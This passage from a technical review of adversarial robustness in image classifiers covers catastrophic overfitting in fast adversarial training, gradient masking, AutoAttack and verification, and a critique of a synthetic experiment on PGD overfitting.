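|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 31.0% |
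| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

Adding a random step before the gradient step more than doubled the error rate of the one-step-trained Inception v3. It also caused more errors than an attack with two gradient steps, so for this network a random direction was a better first step than the gradient. The transferred attack also caused more errors than the direct one on both one-step-trained networks, another sign that their own gradients were misleading.

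Tramèr and colleagues found the same thing on MNIST with several small networks. They trained on FGSM using the predicted label instead of the correct one, to avoid label leaking. One convolutional network had an error rate of 2.2% under FGSM and 14.8% under R+FGSM. Another had error rates of 4.3% and 40.6%. But when they added input dropout to the second network, which blanks out random pixels during training, the error rates were nearly equal, at 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% under R+FGSM. Dropout probably made the training perturbations more varied.

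Training on R+FGSM produced an MNIST network with over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum exists because the network being trained also determines how strong the attack is. Ensemble adversarial training removes part of this dependence by generating some of the training examples from other networks, which Tramèr and colleagues trained beforehand and then left unchanged. Each batch uses either the current network or one of the fixed ones as the source. Training cannot weaken the examples from a fixed network.

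The method protected against transfer attacks, as intended. The last column below gives the highest error rate among 20 transfer attacks.

| Network and training | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
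| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training made the white-box one-step attack slightly more effective, as one would expect if it left the gradients more informative. Error rates under white-box iterative attacks, and under the version of the one-step attack with a random step, stayed about as high as after ordinary one-step training.

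The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which the attackers had no access to the networks. But in a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that a newer transfer attack cut this network's accuracy to 22%. They also report that other researchers had by then made multi-step adversarial training work on ImageNet, with better results.

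### Catastrophic overfitting

The same note mentions a surprising 2020 result from Wong, Rice and Kolter. They trained on a one-step attack much like R+FGSM and matched the white-box robustness of multi-step training. The differences were that they tuned the sizes of the random and gradient steps and stopped training early.

Early stopping mattered because a model could lose its robustness partway through training, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within one epoch (a single pass through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Research on "fast adversarial training", which aims for PGD-level robustness with little more computation than one-step training, has since focused largely on preventing this collapse.

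Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in unusual detail. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. In one epoch, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network went on resisting FGSM. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every few dozen batches, which showed the following sequence:

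1. For 200 to 300 batches, the FGSM and PGD directions drift apart. Their cosine similarity falls from 0.79 to 0.32, but the network still resists PGD.
2. Accuracy under PGD then drops within about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Images that the network had classified by a narrow margin tend to fail first.
3. Accuracy on clean images rises. In one run it went from 73% to 80% over 100 batches, while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.
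4. By the end, the FGSM perturbation is harmless, so the program is in effect training on clean images.

An iterative attack with too few steps can also miss the collapse. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while accuracy under a ten-step attack collapsed. *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives a similar warning about BIM. Like FGSM, BIM starts from the gradient at the original image, so training that makes this gradient misleading can protect a network from both attacks without making it more robust to a general search.

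A collapsed network can also fail under a weaker version of the attack it was trained on. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network, trained with FGSM at 8/255, on FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, because the network had fitted the end of the step but not the points along the way. Teymourian's group call this epsilon overfitting, and it is consistent with what Kurakin's group saw when training at a fixed budget.

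### Explanations from 2026

Pan attributes this collapse to a training loss that hardly changes as the network loses robustness. Pan kept a running average of the network's weights, which changes more slowly than the weights themselves and stayed robust throughout the collapse. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while the network lost 69–77% of its robustness to PGD. Such a small difference in loss creates almost no pull back towards the robust region, and Pan argues that random noise in the updates can carry the weights out of it.

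The measurements explain well why training does not recover, but they are less convincing on why it collapses. Pan's theory assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, yet Pan concedes that it does have one in plain FGSM training and that it eventually shifts the average too. Plain FGSM training is the standard case of the collapse, so something must be pushing the weights in a particular direction.

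*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern (a trigger) in the training images so that the network learns to associate it with a class. The paper proposes that the FGSM perturbation contains a pattern typical of the correct class, and that the network comes to rely on it. This is close to the original explanation of label leaking.

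Their best evidence is that the collapse did not occur when they added a penalty for perturbations that resemble the average perturbation of their class. With a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM with a random start ended at 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. With the penalty, it ended at 44.2% under FGSM and 21.0% under 50-step PGD.

However, Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, whereas a stable network's perturbations formed separate groups. One would expect the opposite if the network were using the perturbation to identify the class. They reply that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. That may be true, but the penalty may simply work by making the perturbations more varied, which also helps in other methods.

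The three accounts are compatible, since one concerns the weights, another the perturbation and the third the shape of the loss along the step. All three describe ways of reaching the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues identified in 2017. Pan's seems to me the best-supported explanation of why the collapse persists, but what causes the collapse is still an open question.

### Remedies and their cost

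Each explanation comes with a remedy. Pan's program checks accuracy under PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if that accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best. Zhao and colleagues penalise weights that are unusually large for their layer, which kept all three of their CIFAR-10 runs stable. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images also restored its robustness, but it tended to collapse again when adversarial training resumed. SORA, a method from Teymourian and colleagues, varies the step size. It uses the previous batch to estimate how curved the loss is, sets a maximum step based on that estimate, and draws a random step below the maximum for each pixel.

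Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared about 20 fast methods with PGD training under the same conditions. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, given as accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 at 8/255. The last row comes from Pan's later paper, which used the same set-up.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 100% |
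| PGD, no averaging | 44.3% | 99% |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 28% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 27% |
| N-FGSM (stronger random noise) | 47.8% | 28% |
| GradAlign (penalises gradients that change direction) | 48.0% | 80% |
| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0% | 37% |
| NuAT (penalises changes in the output) | 50.1% | 42% |
| Pan's method with weight resets | 50.5% | about 50% |

The best one-step methods thus match PGD training on CIFAR-10 with about half the computation or less, but they do not clearly beat it. The fast methods in this comparison used averaged weights, so they should be compared with the first row, even though several score more than five points above the second. The figure for plain FGSM also overstates how well it works, because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse.

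Reliability is a bigger problem than average accuracy. The random-start method's results had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across runs. Without the resets, Pan's method collapsed in two of four runs, and those two runs scored about 7.5% under AutoAttack. With the resets, none of the four collapsed, though Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters, since in one run raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch and lowered final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%.

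Fast training methods that work on CIFAR-10 may not work on other datasets. NuAT's robust accuracy fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training with averaged weights reached 26.9%. On the medical image dataset PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM and 35.5% for SORA. Multi-step training takes more compute, but anyone who uses a fast method on new data should at least test the model against a strong iterative attack throughout training.

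### Whether PGD training can fail in the same way

Like FGSM, PGD follows the network's own gradients and finds only an approximate maximum of the loss. Training on PGD could therefore, in principle, also have a degenerate minimum in which PGD fails but other attacks succeed. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell claim that a weaker attack might succeed where the training attack fails. Something similar happened in the collapsed FGSM networks, where a quarter-length FGSM step did more damage than a longer one.

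Such a minimum should be harder to reach with PGD, because the loss surface would have to produce misleading gradients over a whole sequence of steps, starting from a random point that changes each time. It is still possible, and because the collapsed network resisted three PGD steps, attacks with only a few steps call for caution.

The measurements of Madry models on CIFAR-10 show none of the warning signs found in the one-step networks. Adding a random step weakened FGSM, transferred examples reduced accuracy less than direct ones, and extra PGD steps lowered accuracy by only a few points. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the PGD-trained network with averaged weights scored 54.2% under 50-step PGD and 50.5% under AutoAttack, so PGD overstated its robustness by nearly four points. The same comparison gave about 25% and 7.5% for Pan's two collapsed networks.

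## Testing whether a defence only hides its gradients

A network can score well under PGD because few adversarial examples exist within the budget, or because its gradients lead the attack away from the ones that exist. The second case is called gradient masking, and the FGSM-trained networks whose accuracy collapsed under PGD are one example. Masking gives little protection, because an attacker can use gradients from another model, repair the network's own, or search without gradients.

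Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design causes masking, as opposed to networks that learn it in training. They called the effect "obfuscated gradients" and found three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative. If a defence rounds every pixel to black or white, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.
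- Stochastic gradients come from defences that act at random, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use against the next.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as feeding a network's output back into it many times. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the steps together, and fifty steps with a slope of 0.5 leave a factor of about 10⁻¹⁵.

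### Four warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed four kinds of test result that suggest masking. Every masking defence they knew of showed at least one.

One sign that a defence only hides its gradients is that a one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. An iterative attack has the same budget and can correct its course after every step, so it should do at least as well. BIM with a single step of size ε is FGSM. Suppose the loss on one pixel rises to 0.1 at a change of 0.02, falls back to zero at 0.1, and then climbs to 1 at the limit of 0.2. BIM with steps of 0.01 gets stuck around the small peak, while FGSM jumps over the dip and reaches the highest loss. A defence that puts such bumps around every image will look robust under BIM even though it isn't. A badly tuned iterative attack can also lose to FGSM, for instance if its steps are too few and too small to cross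 the permitted region. In both cases, accuracy under the iterative attack overstates the model's robustness.

A defence is equally suspect if black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, succeed more often than white-box attacks, as transferred examples did on the ImageNet networks trained with one-step attacks.

The third sign is that an attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on how much it can change them. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, so any classifier's accuracy should fall to 0%. If it doesn't, the attack is not working properly.

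Finally, if random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, the gradients must be close to useless, because guessing is a very poor search method in high dimensions. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. On a linear loss with 784 equal weights, random signs typically achieve about 1/28 of FGSM's gain, and even the best of 100,000 guesses achieves about a sixth.

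### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues then attacked nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers had claimed white-box robustness for all nine defences but had not proved it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

| Defence | Form of obfuscation | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
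|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
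| Madry training | none | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

Each defence was tested at the budget under which it was claimed to be secure, so the rows are not all comparable. For example, the budget for cascade adversarial training was half that for the Madry model.

Thermometer encoding shows how the attacks work. It replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Small changes to the pixel usually flip no bits, which shatters the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy under an iterative attack its inventors designed for it. But examples transferred from an ordinary Madry-style network cut that to 67%, which is the second warning sign.

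Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding defence with a technique they named backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the real defence on the image but computes the gradient using a smooth function that approximates the encoding. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below that of a Madry model without the encoding. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack it was trained against.

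Randomised defences required a different attack, which averages the gradient over many random draws. In its original evaluation, random resizing kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, and attacking a wider range of random choices was thought to be computationally impossible. Averaging the gradients reduced accuracy to zero. Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random units in the network, had originally been tested only with a single gradient step.

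### The verdict on the Madry model

Athalye and colleagues concluded that Madry training does not obfuscate gradients. Their attacks fooled the CIFAR-10 network on some images, but no more often than they expected from the original paper. They also noted that Madry and colleagues had already tested for all four signs of obfuscation.

The published results support this under ℓ∞. FGSM does less damage than PGD, and transferred examples do less than direct ones. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell raised the budget on MNIST to 0.5, BIM reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0%. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was considerably higher at PGD's end points, and all along the straight lines between them, than at random points within the budget.

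This verdict has two limits. Athalye and colleagues say their signs may not catch every case of masking. They also did not examine the Madry MNIST network, because when a defence claimed robustness on both MNIST and a harder dataset, they tested only the harder one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reject the verdict, saying that Madry models fail one of the four tests.

### Attacking the MNIST network without gradients

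Meanwhile, the MNIST network was the target of an open competition. Mądry and colleagues trained two copies that differed only in their random starting weights, and kept one secret. Their own strongest attack, with 20 random starts, had reduced accuracy to 89.3%. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that by December 2018 the best white-box attack, by Zheng and colleagues, had reduced it to 88.79%. Outside researchers had therefore lowered accuracy by about another half a percentage point in a year and a half.

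Khoury and Hadfield-Menell contributed an attack that needs only the network's predicted labels. It moves a test image towards each of the other images in the test set in turn, changing each pixel as far as the budget allows. If the original is a 3 and the other image is an 8, the result is a 3 with a faint 8 over it. The attack succeeds if any of these blends changes the prediction.

This simple blending attack reduced accuracy to 90.6%. Its inventors present this as a success for geometric attacks, and it is impressive for such a crude method. It is also mild evidence of gradient masking, since PGD with 100 steps and one random start left accuracy at 91.8%. However, the comparison is uneven because the blending attack tries up to 10,000 candidates per image, and PGD with 20 starts did slightly better.

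### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) aimed to make such comparisons routine. They blamed many inflated robustness results on PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and researchers' habit of running PGD alone. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

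Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point found so far.

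One version maximises the cross-entropy, whose gradient a defence can accidentally reduce to zero. If a network multiplies all its output scores by 1,000, its predictions stay the same, but the probability of the predicted class comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues and found that almost every entry of its gradient was zero until they divided the scores by a constant.

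The other version therefore uses a loss that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 8 and 5 and the correct class scores 10, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4, and it stays at −0.4 if all the scores are multiplied by 1,000. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets up to nine wrong classes in turn.

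Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and succeeds if that change is within the budget. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, uses the network's output scores to decide which to keep, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The table gives accuracy for the two Madry networks and, for contrast, the network with the vanishing gradients.

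| Attack | Madry, CIFAR-10 | Madry, MNIST | Atzmon, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.1% | 98.5% | 81.3% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 90.6% | 79.7% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 44.3% | 90.6% | 41.2% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 93.7% | 40.7% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 88.6% | 48.0% |
| All four combined | 44.0% | 88.5% | 40.2% |

In the last column, an attack that doesn't use gradients beats cross-entropy Auto-PGD by more than 30 points, which is a sign of gradient masking. The CIFAR-10 Madry network shows the opposite pattern, with the three gradient attacks within half a point of each other and the gradient-free Square Attack about eight points weaker. Its accuracy against all four attacks combined is less than two points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with 20-step PGD in 2017.

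The result is less clear for the MNIST network, where Square Attack beat both versions of Auto-PGD by two points. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. Gradient attacks therefore seem to miss a few adversarial examples on robust MNIST networks. The effect is small, though, and the best white-box attack in the competition came within 0.3 points of AutoAttack.

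Most other defences did worse than the Madry models in this comparison. Under AutoAttack, all but one of the 49 networks had lower accuracy than their original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The one-step method of Wong, Rice and Kolter held up well on CIFAR-10, with 43.2% accuracy, but its accuracy on MNIST fell to 82.9%, below that of the Madry network.

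### Proofs of robustness

Even if every attack tried so far has failed, an untried one might succeed. Exact verification removes this doubt for networks small enough to analyse completely. A ReLU unit is linear when it is on and when it is off, so once the program fixes the state of every unit, the whole network is a linear function and finding the worst permitted change is a routine calculation. The program has to cover every combination of states possible within the perturbation budget. Units that cannot switch within the budget add no combinations, but 20 that can switch give about a million. Other methods save time by computing looser limits on the output, but they may fail to certify an image that is robust.

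A proof gives a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison came from a training method designed to make such proofs possible. The method's inventors had proved that the network was robust on at least 93.32% of test images, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a 0.64-point range. The original paper had measured 96.38% with weaker attacks. The 88.5% for the Madry network is only an upper bound.

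This comparison also checks AutoAttack, which can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. Auto-PGD alone left 94.9% of the images correctly classified, so gradient attacks on MNIST were slightly too weak even against a network with proven robustness.

### The MNIST network under ℓ2

Masking is much more serious when attacks are limited by the ℓ2 size of the change. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only on ℓ∞ attacks, but they also tested it against ℓ2 attacks with PGD and reported quite good accuracy even at ε = 4.5. That result should have raised suspicion, because an ℓ2 limit of 4.5 is enough to turn 20 black pixels completely white, and they noted themselves that changes of this size could confuse a person.

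Schott and colleagues attacked the released network with methods that use only the predicted label, which did far more damage than gradient attacks. Their ℓ2 attacks reduced its accuracy to 35%. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) retrained the network using the Madry method and compared it with two others, on 1,000 test images with an ℓ2 budget of just 2. The Boundary Attack in the table starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, checking at each step that the prediction is still wrong.

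| ℓ2 attack, ε = 2 | Ordinary training | Trained on ℓ∞ PGD | Trained on ℓ2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Boundary Attack | 31.0% | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| All three combined | 8.5% | 11.3% | 71.8% |

PGD is stronger than the Boundary Attack against the ordinary network and the one trained on ℓ2 attacks, as expected. Against the Madry-style network, the Boundary Attack is stronger by 64 points. This network's ℓ2 robustness is hardly better than the undefended network's. Any change of size 2 is also allowed under a budget of 4.5, so its true accuracy at 4.5 can't be above 11.3% on these images.

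The thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues found in the network's first layer explain the gap well. Tramèr and Boneh inspected the competition's secret network and found three such filters. Each outputs zero until a pixel's value passes a threshold, then rises linearly. Two have a threshold of about 0.3, with slopes of 0.6 and 1.34, and the third has a threshold of about 0.7 and a slope of 0.86. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so all three filters have zero output, and therefore zero gradient, at those pixels until the value passes about 0.3.

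An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can never push a black pixel past the filters' threshold, so it doesn't matter that PGD ignores this possibility. PGD can still follow the gradient on white pixels, where the filters are active. An ℓ2 attacker can cross the threshold by concentrating the budget on a few pixels. Raising one black pixel to 0.8 takes the steepest filter from 0 to 0.67, which may be enough to affect later layers, but the gradient at zero doesn't reflect this, so PGD can't use it to choose which pixels to raise. The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two images and found that it rose in sharp steps, in directions at right angles to the ones PGD had explored.

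Other researchers had blamed the small size of the network's gradients. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would hamper ℓ∞ attacks too, and those work nearly as well as they should. If their own explanation is right, the problem should be absent on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. They did not run ℓ2 attacks there, but under ℓ1 the gradient attacks were stronger than a label-only attack, as is normal. The gradient attacks cut an ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to below 20%, while the label-only attack left it at 52.7%.

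However, counting thresholding filters is not a reliable test for masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports that thresholding filters and masking often occur together, but that networks with more of these filters sometimes resist label-only attacks better than networks with fewer. The position of the thresholds and how much later layers depend on them presumably matter too.

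Experiments by Tramèr and Boneh are also evidence that PGD training, like FGSM training, can lower its loss by masking gradients, though it doesn't always do so. Tramèr and Boneh trained one MNIST network on whichever of the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient attacks was strongest for each image. Its accuracy was 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack, which indicates that it was masking gradients even though ℓ2 PGD was part of its training. The network trained on ℓ2 attacks alone became truly robust, even though the thresholding filters would have given it a better score on its training attack.

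### How researchers test defences now

Fixed attacks like these can't expose every new way of hiding gradients. Athalye and colleagues therefore urged researchers to finish with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They compared this to the final test on unseen data in ordinary machine learning. If researchers then change the defence to stop that attack, they need a new adaptive attack for the new version.

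Croce and Hein described AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench, a public ranking that covered more than 120 defences by 2022, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). That paper replaces AutoAttack's fixed set of four attacks with a set that a program assembles. AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure robustness, and cites a checklist by Carlini and colleagues that includes adaptive attacks, varied attacks, and evidence that each attack ran long enough to converge.

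Researchers still find gradient masking, including in methods closely related to Madry training. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several recent cases. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES can mask gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and robustness weight. Guo and colleagues described "imbalanced gradients", where one part of the attacker's loss dominates another, and built an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

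Diffusion-based purification cleans each input with an image generator before classifying it. Like PixelDefend, it appeared robust until stronger attacks were tried. Because it is random and requires a very long computation, it is prone to two of the three forms of gradient obfuscation. Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that its robustness collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough random draws, even when the defence takes a majority vote over several purified copies.

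Talluri's software screens for masked gradients before it runs compute-heavy attacks, by checking whether an attack has ended at a point where following the gradient gives no further gain. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the software flagged did have masked gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many masked defences it missed, which matters more to someone relying on the software to rule out masking. Proofs need checking too, since a benchmark by He and colleagues exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

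Designing adaptive attacks takes expert work, and researchers have begun to use AI agents for it. In a 2025 test by Carlini and colleagues, the agent that did best on defences written as simplified exercises broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the defences in researchers' real code. An agent based on a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in real code.

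## The synthetic experiment in which FGSM and BIM beat PGD

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell based their claim about Madry models on a small experiment with artificial data. The data were two parallel sheets of points, so simple geometry gives the right class for every input, and any mistake must come from the training. Photographs don't allow this, because nobody can say exactly how far a picture of a cat can change before it is no longer a picture of a cat.

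The experiment also tested a theory of why adversarial examples exist. Real images seem to lie on a low-dimensional surface (a manifold) in the space of possible pixel values. The codimension is the number of input dimensions minus the surface's dimension, so a sheet has codimension 1 in three-dimensional space and 500 in 502-dimensional space. As codimension grows, more directions lead off the surface, where there are no training data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore expected robustness to fall as codimension grows, even with adversarial training.

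### Circles

Their CIRCLES dataset consists of two concentric circles, one per class, with radii 1 and 3. The ideal boundary is a circle of radius 2, which lies at distance 1 from both. To raise the codimension, they added coordinates that are zero for every data point. They sampled 1,000 random points on each circle for training and did the same for testing.

They trained networks on the circles without any adversarial examples and attacked them with FGSM and BIM under ℓ2. On average over 20 retrainings, robustness fell steadily as the codimension grew. The trend was the same with the Adam and SGD training algorithms, though results varied less between runs with SGD. Robustness probably fell partly because a weight on an input that is always zero doesn't affect the training loss, so ordinary training leaves it at its random starting value. An attacker can use all of these untrained weights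 at once.

The same adversarial examples hardly ever fooled a nearest neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training point. Every training point has zeros in the extra coordinates, so changing those coordinates in an input adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point and can't affect which one is closest.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured whether the FGSM perturbations point off the data surface. The table gives the share of perturbations that lay within 10 degrees of a direction perpendicular to the circle. For comparison, the last column gives the share expected from random directions.

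| Codimension | FGSM perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the perturbations clearly tend to point off the circle. In codimension 500, almost every direction points off it, and FGSM's perturbations did so slightly less often than chance. The measurement is therefore weak evidence about high-dimensional data, to which the theory is meant to apply.

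### Planes

The PLANES dataset, used for adversarial training, consists of two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. The ideal boundary is the plane halfway between them. Even a linear classifier could represent it, so a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units has ample capacity.

The training points lie at the corners of the squares in a regular grid, and the test points lie at the centres of the squares, as far from the training points as possible. With a spacing of √2, 15 training points fit along each side, which gives 225 per plane and 450 in total. Every test point is exactly 1 away from its nearest training points.

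Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained the network for 250 epochs on PGD examples under ℓ2 with ε = 1. This is the largest sensible budget, because the permitted regions of the two classes touch at that value. Their iterative attacks took 30 steps of 0.05, enough to travel 1.5 in a straight line.

BIM still found adversarial examples at budgets below 1, and it needed smaller budgets as the codimension rose. The nearest neighbour classifier made no mistakes at any budget. But if the two grids line up, the experiment's design gives this classifier the correct boundary, which is exactly the flat surface halfway between the planes.

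The layout of the grid explains why the network could fail against perturbations within its training budget. If an attacker moves a test point a distance h straight towards the other plane, the point's distance from the nearest training points becomes √(1 + h²), which is more than 1 for any h above zero. The training attack never reaches such points, because it can move a training point by at most 1. The network may still classify them correctly, but the training does not ensure this.

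Denser grids close most of this gap. Halving the spacing gives 29 points per side, or 1,682 in total. The training attack can then reach points directly above a test point up to a height of √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87. Halving it again gives 6,498 points and a height of 0.97. In the experiment, more data improved robustness, especially in low codimension, but the network trained on 6,498 points was still less robust than the nearest neighbour classifier with 450. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), reports that the gain in high codimension was small.

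These heights are the same in every codimension, so they can't explain why robustness falls as codimension grows. In its theorems, the 2018 paper attributes the fall to the shrinking share of the space around the planes that is close to the training points.

### The claim of overfitting to PGD

The results above concern only BIM. The comparison with PGD is in an appendix and uses a two-dimensional version of PLANES, in which the planes become parallel lines at y = 0 and y = 2. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a network on this data with PGD and plotted the gradient of its loss. The gradient was almost zero everywhere around the data and large only near the midline at y = 1.

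They then plotted the adversarial examples that each attack produced from the test points with a budget of 1. FGSM moved the points straight across to the midline. BIM's points also ended near the midline. PGD's points ended closer to the original line, because PGD used part of its budget to move them along the line instead of across it.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that the network's gradients are small but correct on the data and curve sideways immediately off it. They think FGSM and BIM succeed because they ignore the size of the gradient, while the sideways gradients misdirect PGD. They write that the gradient field is "overfit to the particulars of the PGD attack" and that this makes the network less robust to FGSM and BIM. They call this a case of shattered gradients and say it shows one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, a one-step attack that beats an iterative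 one.

### What the pictures can show

The evidence in the appendix is a set of pictures of one two-dimensional toy problem with codimension 1. The appendix doesn't report accuracy under any of the three attacks.

The choice of budget also makes the pictures hard to interpret. The midline is exactly 1 away from the data, so a step of length 1 straight across lands on it whatever the network has learned. The pictures would look the same for a perfect classifier, whose boundary is the midline. PGD moved the points less far across, so it was the weaker attack on this network. But the pictures don't show how many points the network misclassifies at budgets below 1, where a robust network should make no mistakes.

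Tiny gradients near the data are not a sign of masking either, because cross-entropy flattens out wherever a classifier is confident and correct. Consider a two-class logistic classifier whose score for the lower line is 10(1 − y). Its boundary is the midline, so it is as robust as possible. On the lower line, it assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99995, and the gradient of the cross-entropy is 10 × 0.000045 = 0.00045. At the midline, the gradient is 10 × 0.5 = 5, about 11,000 times larger. A plot of gradient sizes for this classifier would look much like the one in the appendix.

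The sideways curves would be better evidence, because they concern the gradient's direction. But BIM also leaves the data after its first step of only 0.05, and every later step uses gradients measured off the line. If those gradients pointed mostly sideways, BIM should have drifted sideways too. It reached the midline, so the gradients along its path must have pointed mostly across. The curves could still affect PGD, which starts from a random point, if they lie away from BIM's path.

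BIM's success also weakens the argument based on the warning sign. BIM and PGD are both iterative, but BIM did as well as FGSM and PGD did worse, which suggests a problem with PGD as much as with the network.

### Three step rules

The attacks may have differed in how they turned a gradient into a step. Under ℓ2, a programmer can choose among at least three rules:

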